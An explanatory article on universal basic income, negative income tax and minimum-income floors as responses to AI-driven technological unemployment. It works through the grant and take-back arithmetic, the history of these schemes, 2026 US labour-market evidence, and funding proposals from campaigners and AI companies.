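# Universal basic income and tax-funded income floors as responses to technological unemployment

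## What is a guaranteed income floor?

A guaranteed income floor is a level of income below which the state lets no one fall, whether or not they work. Most adults live on their own or a relative's wages, and rich countries have designed much of their welfare systems around this. Unemployment insurance supports people between jobs, and pensions usually depend on years of paid work. An income floor would require neither past nor future employment, so it appeals to people who worry about technological unemployment, the job loss that occurs when machines or software do work that employers used to pay people to do. They argue that if a large part of the population loses its wages while profits and top salaries grow, the state can tax high incomes to guarantee everyone else a minimum income.

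A state can "guarantee" income in two ways. It can promise everyone a payment, or it can promise that nobody will fall below a certain income and pay only the people who otherwise would. Gentilini, Grosh and colleagues note in the World Bank guide *Exploring Universal Basic Income* (2020) that people use "universal" in both senses, which causes much of the confusion in the debate.

### Universal basic income, negative income tax and minimum income

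A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to every person. Most writers start from the definition of the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international educational charity. BIEN's *About basic income* sets five criteria: the payment is made at regular intervals, in cash rather than vouchers, to individuals rather than households, to everyone, and without any check on means or willingness to work. A surgeon and an unemployed cleaner receive the same sum, and it stays the same if the cleaner finds a job. Any adjustment for income happens through taxes.

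The definition does not specify an amount. When BIEN's members met in Seoul in 2016, some wanted it to require an adequate amount, so that governments could not pass off a token payment as a basic income. Others feared that this would rule out small payments that might grow. In *How basic income became impossible to ignore*, Prochazka (2026) recounts that the members left the amount out and expressed their hopes for it in a separate resolution. A payment can therefore pass all five tests and still be far too small to live on. Supporters usually call such a payment a partial basic income.

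Under a negative income tax, the payment is largest for people with no income and shrinks as income rises, until it reaches zero and the person starts to pay tax. Eligibility depends only on income, which the tax office can check. Milton Friedman, the American economist who did most to popularise the scheme, gave the example in 1968 of a family that starts to pay tax at $3,000, with a rate of 50%. With no income, the family receives $1,500. With $2,000, it receives $500, half of the $1,000 by which it falls short of the threshold. With $4,000, it pays tax on the $1,000 above the threshold.

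Europe already has an income floor in the form of means-tested minimum income. *The 2025 Minimum Income Report* (European Commission, 2025) defines it as a safety net of last resort for people who lack sufficient resources, with no requirement of past contributions. People have to apply, and officials check the household's income and often its property and savings. Other conditions vary by country and frequently include looking for work. Claimants must normally be at least 25 in France and 28 in Cyprus, and Cyprus also excludes families with real estate worth more than €100,000. In at least 21 of the 27 member states, the state pays the difference between what the household has and a maximum rate, so extra income generally reduces the payment by the same amount. In 2023, a single person on minimum income had on average 33.8% of the median disposable income, well below the EU's poverty threshold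 of 60%.

American usage has another label, "guaranteed income", which the Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?* uses for an unconditional cash payment to a chosen group of residents. Many trials that newspapers call UBI are of this type. For instance, Finland's trial, which began in January 2017, paid €560 a month to 2,000 people who were unemployed when it started.

### The grant, the take-back rate and the break-even point

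Two numbers are enough to describe a simple floor. The grant, G, is the payment to someone with no other income. The take-back rate, t, is the share of each extra dollar of income that a person loses through new tax or a reduced payment. Someone who earns Y loses tY of it, so that

final income = G + (1 − t)Y.

A person breaks even when the loss equals the grant, tY = G, so the break-even income is Y = G/t. People who earn less than this gain on net, and people who earn more pay in on net.

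Suppose that the guarantee G is $12,000 a year and the tax rate t is 40%. The break-even point is then $12,000 ÷ 0.40 = $30,000. Under a UBI, the state sends everyone $12,000 and taxes all their other income at 40%. Under a negative income tax with the same G and t, a person who earns less than $30,000 receives $12,000 minus 40 cents for every dollar earned. A person who earns more than $30,000 pays 40% of the amount above $30,000. This example leaves out existing taxes and benefits for simplicity.

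| Earnings | UBI payment | 40% tax under the UBI | Final income under the UBI | Payment (+) or tax (−) under the negative income tax | Final income under the negative income tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 | +$12,000 | $12,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 | +$4,000 | $24,000 |
| $50,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 | $42,000 | −$8,000 | $42,000 |

The final incomes are the same in every row, and would be at any other earnings, because the state's net transfer is $12,000 − 0.4Y whether it is made as one transfer or as two in opposite directions. When an interviewer asked Friedman in 2000 how basic income compared with his own proposal, he answered that it was "simply another way to introduce a negative income tax".

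That answer holds only if both schemes use the same G and the same t. Real proposals often differ in these. For example, one plan takes back 50% of earnings below the break-even point and charges ordinary tax rates above it, while another charges a single flat rate throughout. These plans would leave people with different incomes because their tax schedules differ, and either scheme could adopt the other's schedule.

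Under this formula, every designer of a floor has to trade off the reward for work against the number of net recipients. If the guarantee stays at $12,000 and the take-back rate falls to 25%, work pays better, but the break-even point rises to $48,000 and a large part of the middle class switches from paying in to receiving money. If the rate rises to 100%, the break-even point drops to $12,000. This is the pure form of the top-up minimum income used in most European countries. It is the least expensive way to bring everyone up to $12,000 if nobody changes their behaviour, but anyone earning less than that gains nothing from working. Someone who takes part-time work for $10,000 a year ends up with $12,000, the same as before. With a 40% rate they would have $18,000.

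According to IZA World of Labor's *Is unconditional basic income a viable alternative to other social welfare measures?*, social assistance in most industrialised countries was close to this design until around 2000, with benefits withdrawn at a high rate as recipients earned more. Governments have since softened the withdrawal, typically by ignoring part of a claimant's earnings, though the European Commission still finds countries where working longer hours does not always raise a household's disposable income. A new take-back rate would be added to existing taxes. A worker who loses 20 cents of the next dollar today would lose about 60 cents with the 40% rate added. This total is the marginal tax rate, the share of the next dollar earned that goes to tax and lost benefits.

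### Gross cost and net cost

The three people in the table also show why two economists can give very different costs for the same UBI. The gross cost is the payment multiplied by the number of people who receive it, here 3 × $12,000 = $36,000. The net cost is the money that moves from net payers to net recipients after each person's new tax is subtracted from their payment. The person without earnings gains $12,000 and the person on $20,000 gains $4,000, so the net cost is $16,000. The same people who receive the other $20,000 return it in tax, $8,000 from the person on $20,000 and $12,000 from the person on $50,000.

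The person on $50,000 pays $8,000 more in tax than they receive from the grant, which covers half of the net cost. A fourth person on $50,000 would cover the other half. Adding that person raises the gross cost to $48,000 but leaves the net cost at $16,000, since everyone above the break-even point funds their own payment. Tax revenue then covers the grants exactly, because a flat tax at rate t raises G per person when average income equals G/t, which here is $30,000, the average income of these four people.

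A government could also apply the 40% tax only to income up to the break-even point. People earning more than $30,000 would then pay back just their $12,000, and the whole $16,000 would have to come from somewhere else. Plans to fund a floor from high incomes are meant to raise this sum. In the United States, the gross and net costs of a poverty-level UBI differ by trillions of dollars a year, so it matters which figure a politician quotes.

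Net cost is the better guide to who gives up what, but a poor guide to incentives. The person earning $20,000 is a net recipient and still loses 40 cents of each extra dollar, and a small net cost can come with high marginal tax rates for millions of people.

### What still differs between the two schemes

The table shows annual totals, but people pay rent monthly. Under a UBI, the state pays people first and collects the tax later. A negative income tax in its simplest form is calculated from a tax return, so a person who loses a job in March might wait until the next year for the money. The state could pay monthly advances based on estimated income, but it would then have to reclaim money from people whose income recovered, many of whom would have spent it.

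Stigma and paperwork also deter some people from claiming an income floor they are entitled to. The European Commission estimates that between 20% and 50% of eligible people do not receive minimum income, depending on the country, but warns that there is no single validated way to measure this. Gentilini and colleagues name shame as one of the main causes of low take-up in Europe and also cite the time it takes to apply. A UBI avoids most of this because everyone is a recipient from the start. However, this evidence concerns benefits that people must apply for, so it is a weaker argument against a negative income tax that the tax office pays automatically. Such a tax may still miss people with no income, who often have no reason to file a return. Gentilini and colleagues also think better administration could reduce both the stigma and the paperwork of targeted programmes.

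The two policies also look different in a government's budget. For the same three people, a finance ministry would record the UBI as $36,000 of spending and $28,000 of new tax. It could record the negative income tax as $16,000 of spending and $8,000 of tax. The shortfall is $8,000 either way, but the government with the UBI looks more than twice as large. Philip Harvey, an American scholar of law and economics, accepts that the redistribution is identical but doubts that taxpayers would see the two as costing the same. Supporters of UBI answer that more people will defend a payment to everyone than a payment to the poor. Gentilini and colleagues call this reasonable but find little evidence for it in what countries have done.

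### A short history

The pamphleteer Thomas Paine often gets credit for the idea. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), he argued that landowners owe the community rent because no one made the land, and he proposed an inheritance tax to fund a lump sum for young adults and pensions for the old. Thomas Spence's plan from the same year, to share land rents among everyone, was closer to a UBI.

Juliet Rhys-Williams, a British writer and politician, proposed the negative income tax in the early 1940s, during the work on the Beveridge Report, the blueprint for Britain's post-war welfare state. Friedman introduced it to American readers in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) as a replacement for existing welfare programmes. In 1968 some 1,200 economists called on Congress to guarantee incomes, and the first of four government-funded experiments with a negative income tax began.

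In 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed the Family Assistance Plan, a minimum income for poor families. The House of Representatives passed it, but it died in a Senate committee. Friedman, an early supporter, testified against it, chiefly because Nixon meant to add it to existing programmes and because he thought it would discourage work. Congress did guarantee an income to elderly and disabled people, and in 1975 it created the earned income tax credit, which goes only to people with earnings.

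Fears of automation brought the idea back in the 2010s. Swiss voters rejected a national UBI in June 2016, with 23.1% in favour. Andrew Yang, an American entrepreneur, ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination promising $1,000 a month to every adult citizen. He argued that automation had already destroyed four million manufacturing jobs.

### Does any country have a full UBI?

No country pays a UBI that a person could live on. Mongolia ran a small national scheme from 2010 to 2012. In December 2010, Iran began paying each citizen about $40 a month in place of subsidies on fuel and some foods. The payments stopped being universal when Iran later excluded the well-off, as Gentilini and colleagues describe. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a state fund, averaging about $1,600 in 2019 money.

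The Marshall Islands, a Pacific state with about 42,000 people at its 2021 census, has come closest to a guaranteed income floor. Since November 2025 its government has paid registered citizens about $200 every quarter, regardless of income or employment. *Beyond Cash*, by Nematova and Ryu (United Nations Development Programme, November 2026), cites local reporting that 40,714 people received $215.85 each in August. Nematova and Ryu caution that people on remote atolls may find the money harder to reach and use than people in the capital, Majuro. The payments total about $800 a year, or $2.20 a day. A paralegal in Majuro told the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ that a boiled egg there now costs a dollar (*Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration*).

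The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, traces most of the funding to the Compact of Free Association, under which the United States supports the country's budget. The islands' high earners do not pay for the floor, so a government that wanted to fund one from its own citizens' taxes would find little to copy there.

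## Why would job losses to machines call for an income floor, and how far have they gone?

Unemployment insurance already supports people for some of the months between jobs. A permanent income floor is a response to a larger worry, that machines will leave many people unable to earn a living for years or for good. Earlier waves of machinery did not have that effect on the workforce as a whole, and economists disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will.

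### How machines remove work and how it comes back

Machines take over tasks, and most jobs involve several. An accounts clerk might enter invoices, chase late payers and settle disputes with suppliers. Once software can enter the invoices, the firm needs fewer clerks for the same amount of business. Two effects work against this loss. Lower costs let the firm cut its prices, and customers then buy more from it or spend their savings elsewhere, which creates work for other people. New tasks also appear, such as checking the software's entries. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the arrival of new tasks the reinstatement effect.

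Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) write in *The AI Layoff Trap* that these effects have largely made up for the lost work in the past. They also cite David Autor and colleagues, who found that displacement has intensified over the past four decades and that new work has not always kept pace.

The new work may also go to different people. In *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey expects the American economy to create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But it also estimates that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, with a range from 6 to 16 million because it is uncertain how fast firms will adopt the technology. Only about one in seven of these workers could move with little or no retraining. More than 70% of the shrinking employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly in offices, shops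 and transport, while about 60% of the growing employment could be in the best-paid two-fifths.

### When would the labour share fall for good?

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to owners of capital. Mass layoffs alone would not lower it permanently. Its long-run level depends on whether the economy still needs people for something that machines cannot do.

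If AI can draft a contract in seconds but a lawyer must still approve each one, cheap drafting leads to more contracts. The lawyers' approval becomes the scarce input, so they can charge well for it. If AI can also approve the contracts, no client will pay a lawyer more than the AI costs, and that cost keeps falling.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model how AI could change the labour share of income across the whole economy. In their model, production needs physical capital, such as robots and computers, and thinking by people or AI to direct it. If AI only helps people to think, its share of income shrinks towards zero as it becomes plentiful, and the labour share settles at a stable level. If AI can do every essential task without people, and its supply grows faster than human work, the labour share collapses. Computers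 and robots then become the scarce input, and their owners' income rises towards the whole of national income. If AI does some essential tasks and people do others, then by the same reasoning people keep a substantial share of income for as long as production depends on their work.

A falling labour share need not bring unemployment. Growiec and colleagues point out that some people may be willing to work at any wage, so employment could hold up while pay fell. They also cite a 2025 study by Minniti and co-authors, which found that AI development lowers the labour share across European regions.

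### Why a lower labour share widens inequality

Almost everyone can work, but each person has only one working life to sell, whereas a person can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues give US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. Ownership of technology start-ups is even more concentrated.

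In a hypothetical economy, ten households earn the same wage, one of them also owns all the capital, and their total income is $1 million a year. With a labour share of 60%, each household earns $60,000 and the owner receives another $400,000. If the labour share falls to 20%, each household earns $20,000 and the owner receives $800,000 from capital. At that share, total income would have to triple for the other nine to earn $60,000 again. If foreigners owned the capital, the $800,000 would leave the country.

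### Three arguments for a floor

One argument for an income floor is that it would act as insurance, since no one knows whose occupation will shrink next. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, imagine AI displacing call-centre workers first and then some types of lawyers. Existing insurance covers such a loss badly. American unemployment insurance generally replaces about half of the former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, and a person who has to learn a new occupation may need much longer. It also does little for a graduate whom nobody has hired. A floor would pay whatever the cause of the loss, whereas insurance limited to jobs lost to AI would require officials to decide in each case whether AI was the cause, which Dynan and colleagues expect to be very hard.

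The insurance argument justifies paying only people who have lost income, and most people in most years have not. It therefore supports a negative income tax or longer unemployment benefits at least as well as a UBI.

The case for sharing the gains holds even if nobody loses a job. If machines raise total income while wages stagnate, the owners could compensate everyone else and still be better off. Suppose the total income of the ten households doubles to $2 million and the labour share is 20%. Each household then earns $40,000 from work, and the owner receives another $1.6 million from capital. A tax of $180,000 a year would bring the other nine back to $60,000 and leave the owner with more than three times their original capital income, provided that it did not shrink the economy much.

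Dynan and colleagues give several reasons for such a transfer, including that an extra dollar matters more to a poor household than to a rich one and that people with very high incomes can gain too much political power. Opponents can reply that the existing tax system already redistributes part of any gain automatically, and that voters chose how much. Even people who favor sharing the gains may prefer public services or universal basic capital (a stake in productive assets for everyone) to cash.

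Another argument for an income floor is that it would support consumer demand. People who own a lot of capital tend to save more of their income than workers do, so if income moves from workers to owners, too few people may be able to buy what machines produce. Dynan and colleagues consider this a risk if nearly all the gains from AI go to capital, and think it could persist outside recessions. Taxing people who would have saved the money and paying it to people who spend nearly all of their income would raise total spending.

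### Would a UBI stop firms from automating too much?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas ask why firms would destroy their own market if they could see it happening. In their model, identical firms sell the same product, and each decides what share of its tasks, a, to give to AI. Four numbers determine the choice:

- s is the saving on each task that the firm automates
- l is the spending on the firms' product that disappears when a worker loses that task
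- N is the number of firms
- k sets how quickly the cost of integrating AI rises as the firm automates more.

If the wage for one task is 1 and s = 0.4, l = 0.3, N = 5 and k = 1, the AI costs 0.6 per task. The lost spending would be 0.3 if, for instance, displaced workers replaced 40% of their lost wages and workers spent half their income on this product.

A firm that automates one more task keeps the whole saving of 0.4. The five firms share the market equally, so it bears only a fifth of the lost sales, which is 0.06, and its four rivals bear the rest. The firm automates until the next task no longer pays:

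s − l/N − k·a = 0, so a = 0.4 − 0.06 = 0.34.

If the five firms decided together, they would count the full loss of 0.3 and automate only a = 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.10 of their tasks. Competition therefore leads each firm to automate 0.24 more of its tasks than is best for the firms as a group, even before counting the effects on workers.

A voluntary agreement to hold back would not last, because automating 0.34 is each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do. If all five firms stopped at 0.10, profit per task would be 0.005 higher than with no automation. If all five went to 0.34, it would be about 0.024 lower than with none. Yet if four firms stopped at 0.10, the fifth could raise its profit per task by about 0.029 by going to 0.34. A single firm with no rivals would stop at 0.10 because it would bear the whole loss of sales.

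Under a UBI, everyone receives the same payment, so total spending rises by a fixed amount, but losing a job still cuts a worker's spending by as much as before. If this raises each firm's revenue by 0.05 per task, its profit rises by 0.05 whether it automates 10% of its tasks or 34%. Automating another task still saves 0.4 and still costs the firm 0.06 in sales, so the firm still stops at 34%.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas nevertheless see a UBI as useful because it raises the floor under workers' living standards, supports firms' profits and allows time for policies that do change the decision to automate. They favour a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that the firm imposes on its rivals, 0.24 in this example, which would bring a down to 0.10. They also warn that a UBI could slightly increase excess automation if higher profits attracted new firms. With ten firms instead of five,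 each would bear a smaller share of the lost sales, and the excess would grow from 0.24 to 0.27.

Their UBI has no take-back rate, and they say their results do not cover every design. Under a floor that taxes wages, with a payment of $12,000 and a take-back rate of 40%, the income of a worker who loses a $30,000 job would fall from $30,000 to $12,000, a drop of $18,000 instead of $30,000. In the example, this would cut the lost spending per task from 0.3 to 0.18 and the excess automation from 0.24 to about 0.14, if owners and high earners replaced the tax that displaced workers no longer paid. Firms would automate slightly more than before, 0.36 of their tasks, but the level that is best for them jointly would rise to 0.22.

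The size of the problem depends on two assumptions. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' product. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption, they still find too much automation, but money that owners invest also creates demand. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that American manufacturers were adding jobs in November 2026, helped by heavy investment in AI. The model also assumes that displaced workers end up with less income. If they moved to better-paid jobs, automation would increase demand and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses.

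The model thus supports an income floor as a way to maintain spending, but it gives no reason to expect that a payment alone would slow automation.

### How far had job losses gone by late 2026?

#### Unemployment

The American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among people with a bachelor's degree, who hold many of the office jobs that AI could affect, the rate fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. The United States therefore did not have mass unemployment, from AI or any other cause.

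These figures are a much weaker measure of whether work is easy to find. Over the same year employment fell by about 120,000, and the unemployment rate went down only because the labour force shrank by about a million. The Bureau counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work or waiting to return to a job, so the rate leaves out anyone who has stopped looking. A graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed.

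Discouragement explains only a small part of the fall in the labour force. In November the Bureau counted 328,000 people who wanted a job but had stopped looking because they believed there was none for them. Even if nobody had been in that position a year earlier, they would account for less than a third of the decline. Also, about as many people now leave the country as arrive. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua, for *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), that with net immigration this low, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month was enough by most estimates to keep unemployment from rising. Hourly pay had risen by 3% in a year while prices had risen by 3.7%, which one would not expect if employers were desperate for staff, so the economy may not have been as close to full employment as some analysts thought.

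#### Young workers

The evidence is stronger for people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, uses payroll records to study the occupations most exposed to AI. These occupations now employ noticeably fewer young Americans, mainly because employers hire fewer of them, according to MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026). *AI May Reshape the Labor Market by Eliminating Entry-Level Jobs*, a newsletter article by The Intellectualist (2026), reports that the entry of 22- to 25-year-olds into such occupations has fallen by about 14% since 2022. The AI company Anthropic also found slower hiring of younger workers and no rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, according to Bourne (2026) in *Debatable*.

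Comparing occupations exposed to AI with others controls for anything that affects the whole economy equally, such as a general slowdown, but not for factors that affect the exposed occupations most. For example, employers hired unusually many people after the pandemic. If more of this hiring was in exposed occupations, recruitment there would now be lower even without AI.

#### Missing white-collar jobs

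A larger estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. In November 2026 they estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that there were about 31.9 million such jobs, against 33.4 million if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that employers never hired the missing workers.

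The 1.5 million figure is the gap between a count and a projection, so it includes every cause of the slowdown in white-collar hiring. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Timing does not help separate the effect of AI from these other causes, because the decline began a few months after ChatGPT's release and about a year after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates.

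In the same report, the entry-level share of job advertisements in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed. This difference makes AI a more plausible cause, though industries that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

#### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

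Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Its monthly *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October. Employers attributed 28% of them to AI, and consumer goods makers and insurers have joined technology companies in giving this reason, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 160% more than a year earlier, according to a Chinese financial news report, 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

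This is the only one of the four measures that identifies AI as the cause, and it relies on the employer's word. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. Outsiders cannot easily check such a statement, and a company may prefer it to admitting that sales are weak or that it hired too many people. In October the trade magazine Human Resources Director reported that labour-market data did not bear out employers' explanations (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). The monthly figures also vary too sharply to reflect changes in the technology alone, with more than 16 times as many cuts attributed to AI in November as in October.

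The count can also be too low, because a firm that uses AI instead of hiring makes no announcement, and the evidence on young workers suggests that this is more common than cutting jobs. In any case, the 142,393 announced cuts amount to fewer than one in every thousand people in work, and employers' total announced cuts for the year were down 41%.

### The sceptics' argument from comparative advantage

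Ryan Bourne, an economist at the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks it is fruitless to debate a large new entitlement for a jobs crisis that has not arrived. His main economic reason is comparative advantage. Even if machines become better than people at everything, an hour of machine time used for one task can't be used for another, so it makes sense to leave some tasks to people.

Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or teach 10 lessons in an hour, and a person can write one report or teach half a lesson. Each lesson the machine teaches means 10 fewer reports, while each lesson the person teaches means only two fewer. Everyone can have more of both if the machine writes and the person teaches, although the machine is 20 times better at teaching. Bourne therefore expects people to move to other jobs and new industries to appear, as they have before.

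One reply is that even if this arithmetic is right, the teacher may not earn enough to live on. The machine can produce in three minutes the half-lesson that takes the person an hour. If machine time rents for $400 an hour, no school will pay the person more than $20 an hour, because it could buy the same teaching from the machine. If the rent falls to $40, the most a school will pay falls to $2. While machine time is scarce, comparative advantage ensures that some work is worth paying a person to do, but not that the wage is enough to live on. Growiec and colleagues expect AI to spread quickly to whatever computers are available, so the scarcity would last only until firms had built enough of them.

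Sceptics have two good answers. Cheap machines would also lower prices, so $2 might buy much of what $20 buys now, though this applies more to lessons than to rent, since machines cannot make more land. People may also want a human teacher or carer even when a machine is cheaper. Dynan and colleagues expect demand for human care to remain high as the population ages. If there is enough such work, wages need not follow the price of machine time. The disagreement is about how many tasks will remain that only people can do, or that customers will pay extra for people to do. Unemployment figures from 2026 cannot resolve it, because firms still need people for much of what they do.

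### In which future would a permanent floor make sense?

Dynan and colleagues set out four scenarios, rather than a forecast, for the United States over the next 30 years. Each adds to the Congressional Budget Office's projection that productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) outside farming and government will grow by 1.1% a year. The table gives the design of each scenario and the policies that Dynan and colleagues first consider there. Earlier options stay open in later scenarios.

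| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in the number of workers | Who receives the extra income | New policy options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rising tide lifts all boats | 0.5 percentage points | None | Everyone, in proportion to their income without AI | Raise spending and cut taxes to keep them in line with the economy |
| Income inequality increases | 0.5 percentage points | None | The top fifth of earners | More progressive taxes, more means-tested benefits, more public services |
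| Jobs are lost and new jobs emerge | 0.5 percentage points | 2% | The top fifth of earners | Longer or higher unemployment benefits, wage insurance, training |
| Capital wins amid permanent job displacement | 1 percentage point | 6% | Capital owners in the top fifth | Job creation, UBI, higher taxes on capital, public ownership of businesses |

In the first three scenarios, the economy after 30 years would be about 16% larger than projected. With permanent displacement, it would be 35% larger. The authors assign no probabilities to the scenarios, and they leave out the possibilities that AI has little effect or that it helps lower-paid workers most.

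In the scenario where new jobs emerge, about 3 million people would be out of work because of AI at any one time. By comparison, competition from Chinese imports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs from 2000 to 2007. The proposed response to this scenario is still temporary help, because displaced workers can eventually move to other jobs and a payment that weakened their reason to look for one would have a drawback.

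Dynan and colleagues consider a UBI only if displacement is permanent, which at 6% of today's labour force would affect about 10 million people. They argue that if there are permanently too few jobs, policymakers may not mind much if some people stop looking for work. Even then, they do not recommend a UBI, but list it as an option alongside public jobs, earlier retirement, higher capital taxes and public shareholdings. A negative income tax would fit their scheme earlier, because it is means-tested and they consider expanding means-tested benefits as soon as inequality rises.

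It would be hard to tell early on which scenario was unfolding. If displacement is permanent, the unemployment rate ends up 2 percentage points higher and the labour force participation rate, the share of adults working or looking for work, ends up 4 points lower. Spread evenly over 30 years, unemployment would rise by less than 0.1 points a year and participation would fall by about 0.13 points a year. American participation fell by 0.7 points in the year to November 2026, so ordinary fluctuations could hide the change for years.

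Waiting for clear evidence is also politically risky. Dynan and colleagues warn that if the gains go mainly to a small group of owners, that group may become strong enough to block a response. They suggest starting some policies on a small scale now, or passing laws that take effect automatically when an indicator crosses a threshold. Their examples are help for displaced workers if unemployment stays high, and public purchases of company shares if capital's share of income rises too far. A government could attach an income floor to the same kind of trigger, but it would have to choose the indicator carefully, because during 2026 the unemployment rate fell even though fewer people were in work.

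## Who has proposed a floor, and who would pay for it?

In 2025 and 2026, technology executives, campaigners and politicians proposed many income floors for people who lose work to AI. Few of the proposals gave an amount or a tax rate, and most would tax companies, shares or AI services instead of high personal incomes. The clearest exception is a plan by Scott Santens, an American campaigner for basic income.

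### A small basic income and higher top tax rates

*Replace the Standard Deduction With $375 a Month for Everyone* (Santens, 2026) proposes paying every adult and child in the United States $375 a month, or $4,500 a year, starting now. The payment would be a refundable tax credit, which would cut a person's tax bill by $4,500 and give anyone who owed less the difference in cash. In exchange, people would lose the standard deduction, which now exempts the first $16,100 of a single person's income from federal income tax. The credit would also replace several benefits for low-income families, with a guarantee that no family would receive less than before.

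Santens would raise federal income tax at the top. A single person would pay:

- 37% instead of 35% on income above about $250,000
- 40% instead of 37% on income above about $640,000
- 50% on income above $1 million.

For married couples, the thresholds would be about $500,000, $770,000 and $2 million. He would tax dividends and capital gains (profits from selling shares and other assets) at the same rates as wages. He would add a yearly wealth tax, rising from 1% on fortunes above $50 million to 3% on those above $10 billion.

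The break-even point would be about $206,000 for a single person and $412,000 for a couple, so roughly nine in ten Americans would gain. Someone earning $12,000 would receive about $3,300 after tax. A single person on $300,000 would lose a deduction worth $5,635 (35% of $16,100) and pay an extra 2% on about $49,500, or $990. After the $4,500 credit, they would be about $2,100 worse off, less than 1% of their income. Someone on $1.5 million would pay about $85,000 more.

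Santens accepts that nobody could live on $375 a month. He would like to build the payment up to about $2,000 a month per adult with a 10% value-added tax, taxes on land, carbon and intellectual property, and a levy on company shares. The $375 credit alone would cost about $1 trillion a year, of which he expects higher income tax rates to raise about $135 billion. Elsewhere, Santens describes a basic income in which a 10% consumption tax pays for a yearly dividend of $5,500. Anyone who spends less than $55,000 a year on taxed goods would gain.

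Other plans to tax the rich more heavily would use the money for tax relief. *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Khosla, an investor, would tax capital gains like wages and abolish federal income tax for people earning less than $100,000. This would help many workers but would not create an income floor, because people without jobs owe no income tax and would save nothing. Santens makes the same objection to Senator Cory Booker's proposal for a $75,000 standard deduction for couples, which would save a couple on $300,000 about $10,000 a year and a family on $20,000 nothing.

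### What AI executives have proposed

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei supports wage insurance, retraining and incentives for employers to keep staff while displacement is limited. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour on a large scale, he thinks a significant part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. This could be a UBI, which he suggests funding with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. He gives no payment amount or tax rate.

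In the policy framework that accompanied the essay, Anthropic (2026) sorts its recommendations by unemployment rate. At about 5%, it would give people capital accounts, investment savings that could include shares in AI companies. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance and make monthly payments to people who had exhausted their benefits or could not find a first job. It would consider a UBI, alongside public investment funds and employee ownership, only if unemployment exceeded all historical peaks. The company writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that situation. Its candidate taxes include a higher capital gains tax, levies on AI use, and broad consumption taxes, which people on ordinary incomes would also pay.

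Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was once the industry's best-known supporter of a UBI and helped to fund trials of cash payments. By May 2026 he had become less confident in cash payments. Weeks quotes him as preferring "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities", where compute means the processing capacity that runs AI. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that Altman no longer considers fixed cash payments enough on their own.

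OpenAI's April policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, had already proposed a public wealth fund that would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns to citizens, with some of the initial money coming from AI companies. For tax revenue, it suggested "higher taxes on capital gains at the top", corporate income taxes and levies on AI-driven profits or automated labour, according to Fortune (2026). Lichtenberg notes that the paper gives no corporate tax rate. Altman described it as a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). The fund would be a form of universal basic capital. Its payments would rise and fall with its investments, so it would guarantee a minimum income only if the state made up the difference in bad years.

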